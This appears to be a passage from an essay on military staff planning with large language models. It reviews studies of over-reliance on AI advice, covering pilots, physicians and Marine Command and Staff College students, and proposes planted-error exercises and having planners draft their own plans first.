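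The older experiments also had successes. Six of the ten pilots who automatically saw the poor eastern route rejected it, as did seven of the ten who could request suggestions. In an earlier part of the Army study, 15 officers used aids that displayed the likely result of each plan, either as a probability or as casualties and movements on a map. Across two scenarios, ten of the officers changed their minds at least once, and about 37 percent of all final choices differed from the officer's first idea. People often stick with a first decision, so this is a good result for testing a plan against calculated outcomes.

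One of the 15 behaved more like the commanders in Klein's interviews. When the aid gave his attack in the south a 50 percent chance of success, he adopted it without examining any other plan, although a better attack was available. A staff testing a machine's draft needs to decide in advance what result would be good enough, or it may accept the first tolerable one.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases significantly better when they saw a model's list of possible diagnoses, while specialists did not improve. The gains were much smaller when the lists were biased. A junior planner might likewise benefit from a model's draft, even without being able to recognize a sound plan.

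Experts can also ignore advice that is better than their own judgment. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model improved the reasoning of 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, or may have asked the model poor questions.

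### Whether a view of one's own helps

The sketching pilots assessed the situation themselves before anyone suggested a route, and this seems to have helped them notice the risk in the forecast. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Psychologists call this kind of technique a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think when they might otherwise accept the answer.

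A person who has already decided may also ignore good advice. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and they adopted its correct ratings in only 16 percent of cases. Where the AI was wrong, they revised few ratings, and only 17 percent of those revisions moved in the wrong direction. Having their own view thus protected them from most of the planted errors, but it also kept them from much of the benefit of the AI's correct ratings.

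*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used a similar order with 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians. They diagnosed 40 cases alone, then looked at the same cases again that day with a model's help, so each physician had an opinion before seeing the model's. But no group took a second look without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from extra thought. The test of whether seniority changed the benefit was inconclusive (p = .10), and the researchers warned against reading it as a sign that everyone benefits equally.

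These results favour having a headquarters' commander and a few planners write down their own reading of the mission, and at least a rough plan, before anyone opens the machine's draft. This gives up some of the time the draft saves. The staff also lose some of the model's good ideas if they defend their own sketches too stubbornly, so somebody would have to argue for the draft.

### Students at the Marine Command and Staff College

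The most direct evidence of how officers use these tools in planning comes from military classrooms. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the 2024–25 year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which trains mid-career officers for staff work. In four of the college's five planning exercises that year, a small number of students could use a tool that gave access to large language models. Chapa, a faculty member, and Cantu, a recent graduate, drew on student surveys and the vendor's records of how often students used the tool.

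Students used the model most in the early stages, especially mission analysis, and less when they developed and compared courses of action. Chapa and Cantu attribute this to the kind of thinking each stage requires. Planners want many ideas early on, which a model can easily supply, but later they have to sort and choose. The few students who kept using the model in the later stages rated its answers more highly, but Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students may have been the most persistent with the tool.

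Expertise also affected how people used the model. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when an exercise put him in charge of supply or information than when he worked on artillery. In the largest exercise, where many students had jobs in their own fields, they often found the model's answers redundant. Students also tended to ask each other before they asked the model.

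This pattern is sensible if the student wants basic facts about an unfamiliar field, but it is backwards for checking a plan. The recognition reading depends on the reader's experience, and these students used the model most where they had the least experience. They also used it most when forming their view of the situation, the stage at which the flight-planning suggestions had influenced professional judgment. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the model's at every step. This would meet part of the objection if planners did their own analysis first.

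The exercises can't show whether the model made plans better or worse, because nobody scored the plans against those of teams without the tool. The college also didn't plant errors to see who noticed. A student who calls an answer good may mean that it was clear or saved him time, and he may never learn that it was wrong, because a classroom plan isn't carried out against an enemy. The usage records show when students opened the tool but not how much of its text went into their plans. Students also had different jobs and teams in different exercises, so the drop in use later in the process could have several causes.

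The Army War College players did notice, after half an hour, that a model's plan ignored limits on resources, which counts in favour of experienced reviewers. But reports of an exercise can include only the faults that somebody found.

Staff colleges could run a better test at little expense. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used GPT-4o to write plans for writing tasks and had it insert errors: a missing step, an unnecessary step, a wrong step, or steps in the wrong order. Every participant saw the same plans. A college could plant similar errors in a plan for a river crossing. One version might leave out the engineers' bridging equipment, and another might send the artillery forward after the tanks that need its support. Instructors could then compare the number of errors caught by majors and captains, by officers working inside and outside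 their own fields, and by teams that had or had not sketched a plan first.

### What planners learn by making the plan

Even a plan that passes a perfect check will probably have to change once the fighting starts, and whoever changes it has to know why it was designed as it was. Schmitt and Klein counted learning among the most important benefits of planning and wrote that this benefit "has nothing to do with generating a plan". In their view, people plan because planning is a disciplined way to learn about a problem and so develop judgment. They also observed that a good concept carried out well is better than a superior one carried out poorly.

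The flight-planning study gives a small example of this learning. Pilots who drew their routes leg by leg found the place where a change in the storm would matter, while most of those who approved a finished route never looked at it closely. The experiment ended when each pilot chose a route, so nobody knows whether the pilots who drew their own would have reacted faster if the storm had moved. But a commander who has worked out why the main force crosses in the north, and what would make that crossing a mistake, is better placed to notice when it becomes one.

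Approving a plan can also leave a person overconfident about how well he understands it. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people given fluent help from a language model felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. If that holds for commanders, asking one whether he understands the plan would tell his staff very little, and they would learn more by asking what he would do if a bridge the plan relies on were down.

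Commanders have often carried out other people's plans well, but when events went wrong they could turn to the officer who had thought the plan through. With a machine draft, there may be no such officer. The loss is smaller if the staff still works out the tasks, timings and supplies by hand and wargames the plan with the officers who will carry it out, because much of the learning happens during those steps. It is greatest if software does those steps too.

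A commander could also ask the model for a new plan when the old one breaks down, much as the best performer in the missile experiment did when his orders changed. His own understanding would then matter less, as long as he still had a connection to the model and time to read its answer. But the missile planners received their new priorities in a clear message. In battle, somebody has to notice what has changed and describe it to the model, and that person needs to know which changes matter to the plan.

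A staff college could give half its teams a machine draft to approve and the other half a map and the same hours to plan for themselves, then move the enemy's main attack after the exercise battle has begun. Instructors would compare how long teams in each group took to notice the change, how long they took to issue new orders, and whether the new orders worked.
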